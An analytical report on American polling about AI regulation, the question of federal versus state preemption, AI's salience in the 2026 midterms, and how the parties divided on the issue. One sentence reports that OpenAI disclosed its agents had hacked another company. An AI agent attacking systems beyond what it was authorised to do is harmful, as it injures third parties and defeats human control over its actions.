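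Some of this distrust depends on who is in power. In a March 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 44% of respondents trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 47% had little or no trust. Republicans, whose party held the White House, were more trusting, at 54%.

People can distrust the government and still want it to regulate AI more, because they may not want companies to regulate themselves. But distrust does affect which form of regulation people are likely to accept. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports a Harvard–Harris survey in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, far more than the 33% who chose a new agency in Navigator's poll. The word "bipartisan" may explain part of the difference, and so may the format, because Navigator asked people to choose among a new agency, independent experts and other options.

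Both sides can claim to offer the independent experts that people like. Supporters of state laws can point to California's law on outside assessments, SB 813. The industry can point to its voluntary agreement with President Trump in late September 2026, which also includes outside safety assessments. Navigator's result does not show which approach people would prefer. When the AI Policy Institute asked more directly, voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

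### Questions that mention China or a slower pace

Pollsters have put versions of the industry's argument about China to the public, and large majorities usually prioritise safety. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important for the country than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters, eight in ten favoured a careful approach and two in ten favoured moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025).

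Most Americans still want the United States to stay ahead in AI. In Quinnipiac's survey, 81% put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, so at least half of the respondents must have held both views. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 79% wanted the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but most preferred to keep safety and security rules even if development slowed.

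These questions may overstate how much the public would give up for safety, because "slower development" is vague and sounds like a problem for OpenAI rather than for respondents. Support might be much lower if a pollster asked about a law that would delay a new cancer treatment by a year, given how many people expect AI to help medicine. The questions also don't specify how much development would slow, even though California's reporting rules would delay a developer far less than the Sanders–Casar bill.

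Surveys test opinion better when people see the arguments on both sides before they answer. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed 3,610 registered voters on AI and showed them arguments for and against each proposal, which experts on each side had reviewed. More than eight in ten voters in each party supported each of three proposals on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio.

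The Program for Public Consultation (2025) used a similar method in a later survey. Respondents first read about AI's "new capacities and efficiencies in many fields," then that programs might cause harm or be misused. GovTech's *Report Finds Bipartisan Agreement on Government AI Regulation* describes the result as support for government regulation in both parties. Support for rules therefore seems to withstand fair criticism, though it might weaken in an election campaign because voters rarely hear both sides at equal length.

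### One national policy or state laws

Polls on preemption seem at first to contradict each other completely. Three of the surveys below took place in November 2025.

| Date and sample | Who published it | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, 1,022 voters | A children's advocacy group opposed to preemption | A ban on state AI laws that could weaken protections for children | 70% opposed |
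| June 2025, 763 voters | A research group opposed to preemption | The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | 18% support, 55% oppose, 27% unsure |
| November 2025, voters | The same research group | A provision in a military spending bill to block state regulation | 19% support, 57% oppose |
| 22–24 November 2025, 1,978 voters | A technology trade group | A single national policy, or 50 state policies | 71% national, 29% state |
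| 26 November 2025, 14,928 adults | The polling company itself | The federal government blocking state AI laws | About 34% support, 36% oppose, 30% unsure |
| June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | A group favouring safeguards | Three levels of state authority | 16% none, 50% until Congress acts, 20% indefinite, 14% unsure |

The first poll, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, tied preemption to the loss of protections for children, so it is not surprising that most people objected. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from Demand Progress, another advocacy group, has a similar problem. It reports that 76% of adults wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, but lists that question directly after one about AI being used to develop weapons or blackmail people. If people answered in that order, they had just been thinking about those examples.

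TechNet's poll also has problems. Before the main question, it asked voters how worried they were that China could be winning the AI race and whether a single national standard would keep the country competitive. The main question then offered only "a single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own", with no way to choose both or to say "not sure". The poll then presented a series of arguments for a national standard, after which support for one national policy rose from 71% to 75%. The arguments seem to have changed few minds, but the earlier questions may already have persuaded most of the voters who were open to persuasion.

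TechNet also overstated one result when it reported that Americans don't think state and local authorities should set security standards for AI. The question was about "national security standards", which even a strong supporter of state AI laws might leave to the federal government.

Each camp asked respondents to agree or disagree with statements that all favored its own position. This format usually inflates support because some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read. It probably raised agreement in both TechNet's poll, where 69% agreed that a national standard would help start-ups compete, and the AI Policy Institute's, where 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch.

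The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposes preemption, published the two polls in the second and third rows. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin* covers the June survey, and *Poll* covers the November one. The institute says in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that it tried to word a later survey as neutrally as possible, and that survey still found most Americans in favour of strong regulation.

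YouGov, which also carried out the institute's polls, asked a plainer question of its own. *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states* (2025) does not mention Congress, a military bill, China or children. If its results are listed in YouGov's usual order, from strong support to "not sure", they show an almost even split, with 30% unsure. The institute's November question also used the word "block", so that word alone can't explain why opposition was about 20 points higher in the institute's poll. Some voters may have objected to putting an AI provision in a military spending bill. The institute also surveyed voters, who are more likely than other adults to have an opinion.

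Much of the apparent contradiction arises because the polls asked different questions. TechNet asked who should write the rules, while the Institute for Family Studies asked whether to stop the states from writing any. The AI Policy Institute offered a middle option, letting states regulate until Congress acted, and half of its respondents chose it, including 54% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans. Consistent with this, Annenberg found in spring 2026 that 52% of adults wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were unsure.

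The most likely interpretation is that most Americans would accept a national law that replaced state laws if it contained substantive rules. Both sides claim more than this. It does not support preemption without a federal standard, which critics say Leading the Future has backed, and it gives little support to keeping state laws permanently. Around a third of adults were unsure in the two most neutral surveys, so opinion could still change a lot.

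### What survey experiments add

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly vary the question to learn how much one feature of a proposal matters. If two randomly chosen groups answer differently, the change in the question is the likely cause. An ordinary poll can't show this because everyone gets the same question.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. The researchers showed participants pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. Each proposal prioritized safety or innovation, put government or technology companies in charge, and worked nationally or internationally. The sample came from commercial panels rather than a random draw, but comparisons between the proposals' features are fairly reliable because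 the researchers assigned those features at random.

Across the seven countries, people chose safety-first proposals 12 points more often than innovation-first ones. In many pairs both proposals had the same aim, so a preference for safety could not affect the choice. If the two aims appeared equally often, people chose the safety-first proposal about 60% of the time when the aims differed. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety, so their figure was probably somewhat higher.

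That preference is clear but less lopsided than the 73% to 23% split in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. People in the experiment also had to consider who would be in charge and at what level, as they would with a real law. The other two features mattered much less, with differences of only about three points. On average, people rated even the less popular features above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that they care more about having some regulation than about its exact design.

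Many people in other countries also want AI regulated. In the same survey, Chinese, British and American respondents supported regulation most strongly, followed closely by Germans and Brazilians. South Africans and Indians were the least supportive, but even their support was considerable. British, German and American respondents had the strongest preference for safety over innovation. Indians had a weaker preference, and any preference in China was too small to distinguish from chance. Americans differed most clearly on international rules. They had no clear preference between international and national rules, while people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules and the Chinese preferred national ones. People in the two countries that lead in AI may feel they have more to lose by sharing control.

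In a two-day survey by the AI Policy Institute, voters' answers changed substantially with the alternatives they were offered. When the only alternative was no regulation, voters favoured a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, they rejected the same ban by 66% to 21%. Support for banning local data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative included AI guardrails. Supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill could cite the 63% from this survey, and its opponents could cite the 21%.

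The institute also compared its own favoured option with a weak alternative. It asked people to choose between mandatory standards that would stop AI from creating biological weapons or evading human control, and a policy that made users alone responsible for illegal activity. People preferred the standards by 78% to 8%, but few supporters of light national rules would accept the second option as a description of their position. When the institute asked only whether people supported national-security testing of the most capable models, the margin was narrower, at 59% to 23%.

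There is less evidence about how voters respond to party leaders. A controlled test would describe one proposal to everyone and tell a randomly chosen half that President Trump supported it. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* found that voters agreed more with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by Marc Andreessen. But the statements differed in content, so voters may have been responding to the words, the speaker or both.

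The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024. Two years later, after the Trump administration had embraced the industry, Republicans' view had improved and Democrats' had become much worse. This change is consistent with voters following their leaders, but many of the companies' own actions in those years could also have upset Democrats.

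### From a principle to a bill

Legislators have to pass specific rules. Gallup found in 2025 that people wanted to keep safety rules, but it did not ask them which ones. If 75 voters in 100 wanted stricter rules, 30 of them might be thinking mainly of jobs, 25 of children and 20 of catastrophes. A bill like California's SB 53 addresses only catastrophes. All 75 might tell a pollster that they support it, but it would not address the main concern of 55 of them.

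The parties can also agree on a goal but divide over how to reach it. In the AP–NORC survey, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to protect workers, keep AI under human control and promote innovation. A bill to protect workers might let them sue an employer that used AI to dismiss them, or it might pay for retraining, and each version would lose some supporters of the goal. *How New Issues Become Polarized* draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and case studies of debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It identifies four triggers that can make a new issue partisan, including competing definitions of the problem and the choice of policy tool.

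Voters also learn about a bill from people who want it to pass or fail. In May 2026, Tech Oversight (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, polled likely voters in two House districts about the Obernolte–Trahan bill, which would set federal AI rules and override state ones. The group said the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and would give up child safety and consumer protection laws and get nothing in return. A supporter could describe the same bill as the single national policy that 71% of TechNet's respondents preferred. Someone who likes national rules but dislikes stopping states from making their own could support or oppose the bill, depending on which description they hear and how strict they think the federal rules are.

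According to the Institute for Family Studies, when the House passed the budget bill in May 2025, Americans did not know that it contained a moratorium on state AI laws. Even people who know about a bill may not care enough to act on their opinion. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, conducted for a new group that Alex Bores had launched. Half of them thought AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last among the 13 issues they said they cared about.

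## How much voters care about AI compared with other issues

Voters can want AI regulated without choosing a candidate because of it. An issue's salience is how much weight people give it compared with other issues, whichever side they take. Salience can matter more to a candidate seeking votes than the size of the majority on one side.

A candidate can gain votes by opposing AI regulation, even though most people want more of it, if those who want less are more likely to vote on the issue. Suppose 100,000 people vote in a House district, of whom 66,000 want more regulation and 12,000 want less, the same shares that Navigator found nationally in October. If 1% of the first group would switch their vote over the issue, a candidate who opposes regulation loses 660 votes. If 10% of the second group would switch, perhaps because they work in the industry, the same candidate gains 1,200 votes,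 for a net gain of 540.

Voters who care about AI also need to see a difference between the candidates on the issue before it can affect their choice. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI, the highest share for any of the 12 issues surveyed.

When voters care little about an issue, lobbies have more room, because a lawmaker who sides with the industry risks losing few votes. Senior congressional staff expected little voter pressure on AI in 2026. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them in April which issues would matter most to voters, only 6% put AI and data centres in the top three, while 93% named inflation.

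### Four ways to measure salience

In an open question, people name the most important problem in their own words, and the pollster later sorts the answers into categories. In a pick-several question, people choose several issues, for example five, from a list. In a rating question, people rate the importance of each issue separately, so they can call all of them very important. Exit pollsters interview people who have just voted and usually ask them to choose one issue from a short list.

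These methods can give very different results for the same opinions. In a group of 100 voters, for example, two might think AI is the most important issue, and another 18 might rank it second to fifth. Another 40 might think it is very important but rank at least five other issues above it, and the remaining 40 might not think it is very important.

| Method | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|
| Open question about the most important problem | 2% |
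| Pick five issues from a list | 20% |
| Rate each issue, counting "very important" | 60% |
| Exit poll with one choice from a list | 2% if AI is on the list, 0% if it is not |

A campaigner could, without lying, quote the 60% to make AI look like a decisive issue or the 2% to make it look like a minor one.

Figures for healthcare also vary widely between polls that ask different questions. In September 2026, 3% of Americans named it as the country's most important problem in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, which uses an open question. In October, 41% put it among their top five issues in a Navigator Research survey. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found that 68% of registered voters called it very important to their vote.

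### Where AI ranked in 2026

The clearest evidence that AI became a higher priority for the public comes from polls by Navigator Research, which asks people to select the top five issues for the president and Congress to focus on. In December 2025, 7% chose AI. The share reached 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest rise for any issue Navigator tested that year. In October, AI was about level with crime and taxes, but far behind inflation and the cost of living (61%) and jobs and the economy (44%).

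The rise is probably real. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone would rarely move a figure of this size by more than three points from one poll to the next. The 21% figure itself is easier to misread, because it is a much weaker result when people can choose five issues than when they can choose only one. On a list of 20 issues, the average issue would get 25% if everyone chose five.

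Gallup's monthly poll shows no comparable rise. It asks a random sample of adults, by telephone, an open-ended question about the most important problem facing the country, with a margin of error of four points for July's 1,200 respondents (Gallup, 2026). The closest category to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", was named by 1% in December 2025, according to an earlier release (Gallup, 2026), and by 1% again in August and September 2026. In most of the months between December and August, it was below half a percent. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

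The two series are compatible if most of the people who newly chose AI ranked it third, fourth or fifth. Navigator Research's separate *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) supports this explanation. It asked 1,500 likely voters in May which single issue Congress should make its top priority, and only 1% chose AI, even though it was listed as an option. The comparison is imperfect because the survey covered only battleground districts and came before the autumn rise.

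In July, Daniller and colleagues asked voters which one issue they would most like to hear their local congressional candidates talk about, again in their own words. Economic issues led with 29%. The published results list only answers given by at least 4% of voters, which included taxes and foreign policy but not AI. Alec Tyson, the lead pollster at Ipsos Public Affairs, also said in an article carried by the website techyes (2026) that AI and data centres were not near the top when people were simply asked what was on their minds, "at least not yet".

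### Rankings that left AI out

Some well-known rankings of national issues omit AI because the pollster never offered it as a choice, so readers who see only the results might wrongly assume it came last. In May, Gracia and Shepard (2026) reported in *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* how Americans rated 13 national problems. The role of money in politics came first, with 74% calling it a very big problem, followed by the affordability of health care at 73%. The full question, which Pew Research Center (2026) published, includes climate change and two kinds of terrorism but not AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) asked likely voters in February to choose among eight issues, including energy policy and climate change, and also left out AI.

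Pollsters have good reasons to keep their lists of issues stable. Pew has asked about some of its 13 problems since 2016, and a longer list tires respondents. But stable lists are slow to include new issues. Navigator's battleground survey didn't include AI as an option in any of its four rounds between February 2025 and February 2026, so the 1% who chose it in May can't be compared with an earlier figure.

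Shortly before the election, Gallup also asked voters to rate the importance of individual issues. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). AI was not in the top three, but that is evidence of its lower importance to voters only if Gallup asked them to rate it. An AP–NORC survey provides a better comparison. The economy and living costs ranked well above AI in that survey, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

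### What moved voters in November

PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that on election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly three in ten for healthcare, immigration, the war with Iran and everything else. Even if AI was on the list, it was probably the top issue for only a small share of voters.

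Many voters were also focused on President Trump. A month before the election, Kiley and colleagues found that 44% of registered voters thought of their vote for Congress as a vote against him and 19% as a vote for him. Someone voting mainly to oppose or support the president has little reason to compare the candidates' positions on AI.

In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted after a campaign in which data centres were an issue. CBS News (2026) reported that, in exit polls, people who opposed building data centres in their community voted for Brown. This might suggest that the issue helped him win, but it does not establish that it did.

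The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because most voters oppose data centres. Suppose 75% of Ohio's voters opposed a local data centre and Brown won 52% of the total vote. To do that while losing among opponents, he would have needed more than 58% of data centre supporters, who lean Republican nationally. Almost any Democrat who won the state would therefore also have won among opponents. To show that the issue changed votes, a survey would have to find Brown voters who would have chosen Husted if data centres had not come up.

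Kiley and colleagues asked voters about elected officials who supported building data centres in the voters' area, which comes closer to measuring electoral risk than asking about the data centres themselves. They found that 61% of voters disliked such officials and only 8% liked them. Among Republican voters, 44% disliked them and 14% liked them. These results should worry an official who backs a project. But people can dislike one thing about a candidate and still vote for them, and the researchers did not ask voters to weigh data centres against the party they usually support.

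### Why AI rose in the autumn

Navigator's figure rose by four points in the eight months to August and then by ten points in the next two months. A good explanation has to account for both the overall increase and the sudden acceleration.

Workers' fear for their jobs has grown more gradually. In September 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. The figure had jumped once before. It stayed between 13% and 17% until 2021, then reached 22% in 2023, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*. The latest seven-point rise implies that it had slipped to about 20% by 2025.

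Many more people expect AI to harm other workers. Gallup found in 2026 that 79% of Americans thought it would reduce the number of jobs in the country over ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62% to 75%. The gap between the 79% and the 27% may help explain why AI is a top-five issue for many people but the top issue for very few, because job losses across the country over ten years feel less urgent than this month's rent.

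Gallup takes these readings only once a year, so they can't show whether fear for jobs increased suddenly in late summer. That fear was already above its earlier range in 2023, yet only 7% of people made AI a priority in December 2025. Job fears probably made the autumn rise more likely but didn't trigger it.

Opposition to local data centres doesn't fit the timing well as an explanation either. Annenberg found a 12-point increase between early spring and midsummer, before most of the rise in Navigator's series. Navigator's October poll also asked people to choose their top two concerns from a list of possible harms from AI that included higher energy costs, which were not among the three most common choices. Data centres may have made AI more visible, especially where developers wanted to build, but they don't seem to be the main reason people made it a national priority.

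Security incidents fit the timing better. In the months before the October poll, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked another company, and an Anthropic researcher who feared human extinction resigned. In that poll, 44% of Navigator Research's respondents chose safety and security as one of their top two concerns about AI, compared with 35% each for the economy and for effects on society such as fake content. But the safety category covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity, so the 44% includes people worried about fraudulent phone calls as well as people worried about extinction. The figures also describe everyone in the survey, not just the people who had recently started to treat AI as a priority.

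Campaign coverage fits the timing about equally well. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance ran their ads in September and October, when journalists were also writing about the AI industry's election spending. The two larger networks' ads are a less likely cause, since most of them did not mention AI.

The incidents and the campaign probably both contributed, but four readings of one survey aren't enough to separate their effects. Later readings should help. If the campaign was the main cause, the share choosing AI should fall after the election. It should fall less if people are mainly responding to the technology, and another serious incident could raise it.

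### Concern about AI that shows up as something else

AI may influence more votes than these figures suggest, because people often experience its effects as part of another issue. A customer service worker who loses a job to a chatbot might tell Gallup that the country's biggest problem is unemployment. A family whose electricity bill rose because of a new data centre might say the cost of living. Gallup would count neither answer under technology.

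Gracia and Shepard report that the share of adults who called unemployment a very big problem in Pew's surveys rose from 25% in February 2025 to 36% in April 2026. AI may account for part of the change, but partisanship looks like the larger cause. The share rose from 27% to 45% among Democrats but only from 21% to 25% among Republicans, and Democrats became more worried about every economic problem in the survey after Trump returned to office.

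Anger at the AI industry's election spending could similarly show up in polls as concern about money in politics, the top problem on Pew's list. But that anger can't have added much to the concern, because 72% of respondents already called money in politics a very big problem in February 2025, six months before Leading the Future launched.

A rough calculation shows how much concern about AI might be hidden in answers about other issues. In Gallup's September results, 1% named technology, 1% unemployment or jobs, 13% the cost of living and 11% the economy in general. If everyone who named jobs was thinking of AI, along with a tenth of those who named the cost of living or the economy, the total for AI would be between 4% and 5%, including the 1% who named technology. That is at least four times the figure for technology alone and more than healthcare's 3%, but less than half of immigration's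 10%. Even under these generous assumptions, AI would be a second-rank issue.

Pollsters could estimate how many people express a concern about AI by choosing another issue, such as jobs. They could randomly assign respondents to see a list of issues either with or without AI. If 44% chose jobs when AI was on the list and 48% did when it was not, the difference would suggest that about 4% of respondents had been using "jobs" to express a concern about AI. A simpler method is to ask people who name jobs or prices what they think is causing the problem.

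Voters who care about AI because of its effect on another issue may not want an AI law. A candidate can satisfy someone worried about electricity bills by promising to make data centres pay for their own power lines, and someone worried about layoffs by promising better unemployment benefits. Neither promise would help prevent the catastrophes that California's and New York's laws address. Concern about jobs and prices could therefore make AI an important campaign issue while putting little pressure on Congress to regulate frontier models.

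## How politicians took sides and whether AI is becoming a party issue

Few voters chose candidates based on their positions on AI, so elected officials were fairly free to choose their own. In 2023 those positions had little to do with party. By December 2026 the leaders of the two parties had moved well apart, but members of each party also disagreed with one another.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license developers of the most capable models. That September Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri, its senior Republican, published a joint outline for a law that would create an independent licensing body. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, brought in executives and critics to brief senators of both parties, but Congress passed no law on frontier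 models.

The first clear party division came over President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which made developers share safety test results. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, and President Trump did so on his first day back in office. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) sums up Trump's approach since then as "build faster, regulate less, beat China".

### The ban that the Senate struck out

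With Biden's order gone, the states were the only American governments writing binding rules for AI developers, and the industry's allies in Congress tried to stop them. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their budget bill, which the House passed by one vote. Some of them voted for the bill without noticing the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a congresswoman from Georgia, said afterwards that she would have voted against the bill if she had known the ban was in it.

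In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, linked the proposed ban on state AI regulation to federal broadband money, so that states that kept regulating AI would lose some of their funding. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him and then changed her mind. She and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed removing the whole provision. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

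The senators were more divided than the count suggests. Cruz voted to strike the ban after his deal collapsed, and other supporters probably did the same. But Republicans held 53 seats, so the ban could have survived if nearly all of them had wanted it. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had asked Congress to drop it.

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language that November. This time they hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. This attempt also failed when congressional leaders left the language out of the final text in December.

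### An executive order in place of a law

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so this order relies on lawsuits and funding conditions. According to Broadband Breakfast, the order told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband money left over after they have paid to build networks. A state could therefore lose funds even if no court had ruled against its law.

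In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed statement about state AI laws. The statement describes a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. Under implied preemption, a court can find that federal law overrides a conflicting state law even though Congress never said so. The argument looks weak for AI because Congress has not passed a set of AI rules that a state law could conflict with.

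Colorado is the best example of a state where federal pressure may have worked. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over the state's 2024 law. Before any court had ruled, the legislature replaced it with a version that relies mainly on notices to the public, which Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed on 14 May 2026. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits weren't the only reason for the change, since Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it and the legislature had already postponed it.

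Other states kept regulating AI after Trump's order. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later. In June 2026, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

### The bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most prominent preemption proposal in June. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

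The version they introduced, the FRONTIER Act, is more specific. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still enforce their general laws, protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. The bill would leave much of state law alone, but California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal mostly with the areas it would restrict.

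In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described several other bills with sponsors from both parties. None had enough support to pass.

| Sponsors | Main requirement | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Large developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House |
| Thune (R) and Klobuchar (D) | Companies test for catastrophic risks and report them | Text not yet released |
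| Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | The Energy Department tests advanced AI, including for loss of control | Sponsors pressing for a vote |
| Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | Powerful models have a "kill switch", and Homeland Security can order shutdowns | Lieu seeking support |

Senate negotiators were also considering a much stricter deal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws but place a duty of care on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. It would also let the government block unsafe models. Of all the preemption proposals, this one comes closest to what polls suggest most Americans would accept, a national law with substantive rules.

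After the election, Trahan proposed changing how the FRONTIER Act treats state laws. Her summary of 19 November calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. If the federal law gave developers ten days to report a serious incident, for example, it would replace California's 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour one, whereas an ordinary override would replace both.

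Other comparisons would be harder. If a state required reports within 72 hours but covered fewer kinds of incident than the federal law, someone would have to decide whether the state law was "more protective". A floor would also give the industry little of the uniformity it has asked for, because companies would still have to check every state's rules. Republicans who supported the original bill for the sake of uniformity may not support the new one.

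As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed any preemption law. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and, by one Democratic senator's estimate, could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would still need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and 11 to override a veto, along with two-thirds of the House. Smith expects the election to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks it could bring a federal standard. Basu, writing before the vote, could hardly imagine consensus on federal regulation before early 2029, whoever controlled Congress. They disagree mainly about what Trump might be persuaded to sign.

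### Republicans: the White House and its critics

In September, after leaders of several AI companies called for slower development, Trump dismissed the warnings as a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

David Sacks, who had been his AI adviser, said that if OpenAI and Anthropic think development is moving too fast, they can slow themselves down without using Washington to hold back their competitors. House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed that the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and warned that the country would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Supporters of a common rule usually reply that it is needed because a company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't.

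Trump mainly resists Congress writing restrictions into law, but he is open to some other kinds of government involvement. In June he told reporters that he would talk to AI companies about federal stakes in them, an idea close to a proposal from Bernie Sanders, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). In late September his administration reached a voluntary safety agreement with the industry.

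Other Republican leaders have been more open to legislation. John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, worked with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on their testing bill, though he doubted it would get "any traction". Tillis rejected the word "hoax" and thought the industry should first work out how to regulate itself, after which Congress "could codify some of" the results. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supported overriding state laws but wanted the Energy and Commerce Committee, not Obernolte, to write the bill.

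Hawley is the most prominent critic in the Senate. He has been investigating what he calls AI's "existential risk" and wants to make the government's informal testing of advanced models permanent. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) cites a Politico report that his "populist push" was exposing a schism in the party.

He was not alone by then. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said that a warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei had convinced him "we must slow down development". Rogers was in a close race in a swing state, so he had an electoral reason to say this. Expressing concern to a reporter is easier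 than voting against the president, so these lawmakers may not all vote for a bill.

Republican governors have another reason to oppose preemption, since it would take away their own power. Ron DeSantis of Florida argued in November 2025 that barring states from regulating AI would be a subsidy for big technology companies. Greg Abbott of Texas paused permits for large data centres, showing that a conservative governor can restrict the industry without disagreeing with Trump about catastrophic risk.

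### Democrats: several kinds of regulation

Democrats mostly agree that Congress should regulate AI. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that they generally favoured heavier regulation than Republicans did, although members of both parties were "all over the map".

One group comes from the states that wrote the first safety laws. Curi lists two of its members among the congressional candidates to watch in November: Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53 and SB 1047 in California, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's original AI law. They favour requirements that developers can meet while continuing to build AI. Sanders and Greg Casar would go much further and have proposed banning superintelligence. Abdul El-Sayed, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, supported such a ban and a cabinet-level agency for AI, and called AI the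 most important issue of the election.

Other Democrats have been more willing to accommodate the industry. Trahan said in June that her draft with Obernolte would meet AI's dangers "without smothering American innovation". Three Democratic governors have also softened or stopped safety bills. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Hochul negotiated amendments to the RAISE Act, and Polis signed Colorado's weaker replacement. Governors have to worry about employers leaving the state, so Democratic governors may be closer to the industry's position than Democratic legislators are.

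Preemption has divided congressional Democrats more sharply than safety testing. On the day Trahan and Obernolte released their draft, the House Democrats' AI commission rejected it, saying that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Ted Lieu of California, who led the commission with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, added that the commission "only speaks for itself". The labour federation AFL-CIO, the civil liberties group ACLU and Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group led by Public First's Brad Carson, also opposed the draft's limits on state laws. In September Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing about AI.

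Trahan's proposal for a federal floor may settle some of this dispute, because it removes the feature her Democratic critics disliked most. Cantwell had said she would oppose preemption if the federal standard was too weak, and a floor would let states set stricter rules.

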